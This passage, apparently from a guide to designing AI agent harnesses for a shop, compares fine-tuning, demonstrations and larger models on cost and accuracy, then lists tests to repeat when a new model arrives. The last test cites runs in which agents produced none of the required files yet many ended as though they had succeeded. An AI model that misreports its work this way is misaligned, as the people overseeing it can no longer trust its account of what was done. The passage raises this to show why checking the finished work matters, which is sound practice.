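Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to add facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues gave models new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested what the models could infer from it. Fine-tuned models could generalise surprisingly narrowly, and in some cases models with the information in their context did better. The researchers improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences in context and adding these to the training data. For example, if the shop's training text included "The Halo lamp replaced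 the Aurora", they would add "The Aurora's successor is the Halo".

Fine-tuning therefore suits stable behaviour that the agent repeats thousands of times, such as using a tone of voice or a set of labels. Information that may change next month, such as a return limit, belongs in the context. However, training helped with general skill at unfamiliar problems on *Continual-ARC*, while notes did not.

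A larger model is the simplest remedy when the agent has the right information but can't combine it. Even then, a better harness may be enough. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 49% to 76%. With the best of these harnesses, the small model beat GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four. That comparison favours the small model, because GPT-5.4 might have moved ahead again with a harness of its own. A harness designed by people also still did better on tasks whose reasoning was hard to turn into fixed steps.

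### When demonstrations cost more than the alternatives

Demonstrations need no training, but the shop pays for them every time it calls the model. Suppose each call contains 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens about the case, and the model writes 200 tokens. Suppose also that the small model needs 100 demonstrations of 150 tokens each to match the accuracy of the other two options. The prices are invented.

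| | Small model with demonstrations | Fine-tuned small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per call | 16,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.50 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| Cost of 1,000 calls | $8.65 | $2.30 | $6.90 |
| Cost of fine-tuning | none | $600 | none |

From the first call, the larger model costs less than the small one with demonstrations, even though its input price is six times as high. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than demonstrations after about 94,000 calls and cheaper than the larger model after about 130,000. If the agent makes five calls per email, it reaches those points after roughly 19,000 and 26,000 emails.

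The result depends heavily on the number of demonstrations. The small model is cheaper than the larger one with 76 or fewer demonstrations. With ten, it costs $1.90 per 1,000 calls, less than the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning would never pay for itself.

The result also changes if the provider stores the unchanging start of the prompt and charges a tenth of the usual price for it. The costs per 1,000 calls then fall to $1.45 with demonstrations, $1.40 with fine-tuning and $4.20 with the larger model, and it takes 12 million calls for fine-tuning to recover its $600. The shop loses most of this discount if the harness chooses different demonstrations for each email.

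Demonstrations included at every step add more tokens as tasks get longer. In the repair tests by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max with the basic harness took about 44 steps per task, using 770,000 input tokens and 19,000 output tokens. Adding 15,000 tokens of demonstrations to every step would increase the input by about 85%.

Accuracy is rarely equal, and small differences in it can outweigh all these prices. Without the discount, five calls to the larger model cost about 3.5 cents per email. If the larger model prevents one mistaken $30 refund in every thousand emails, it saves 3 cents per email, which nearly covers that cost.

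### Tests to repeat with a new model

A model that does best in one harness may not do best in another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on conduct rules for banks. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the harness included a reviewer, following the rules 93.6% of the time, and last when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. Many of the differences between models were within the margin of error, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to test a new model in the harness that will run it.

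The old and new models should attempt the same tasks, with enough tasks that chance is unlikely to explain a difference of a few percentage points. For each test, the designer should record the success rate and the cost per completed task.

1. Run both models with the full harness and with a minimal one. These four runs show whether the harness has gained or lost value.
2. Remove one component at a time. Long instructions, summaries and planning steps are good places to start, since a stronger model may no longer need them. Components that earlier failed because the model was too weak, such as a review step, deserve another trial.
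3. Compare no demonstrations, two, and the present number.
4. Put the correct information in the prompt by hand and compare the result with what the agent achieves through its own retrieval.
5. Plant an outdated note, a false tool result or an earlier mistake in the context, and see whether the agent notices it.
6. Check the finished work instead of the agent's report of it. In Wang and Huang's tests, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended as if nothing had gone wrong. For the shop, the check would be whether the right refund appears in its payment records.
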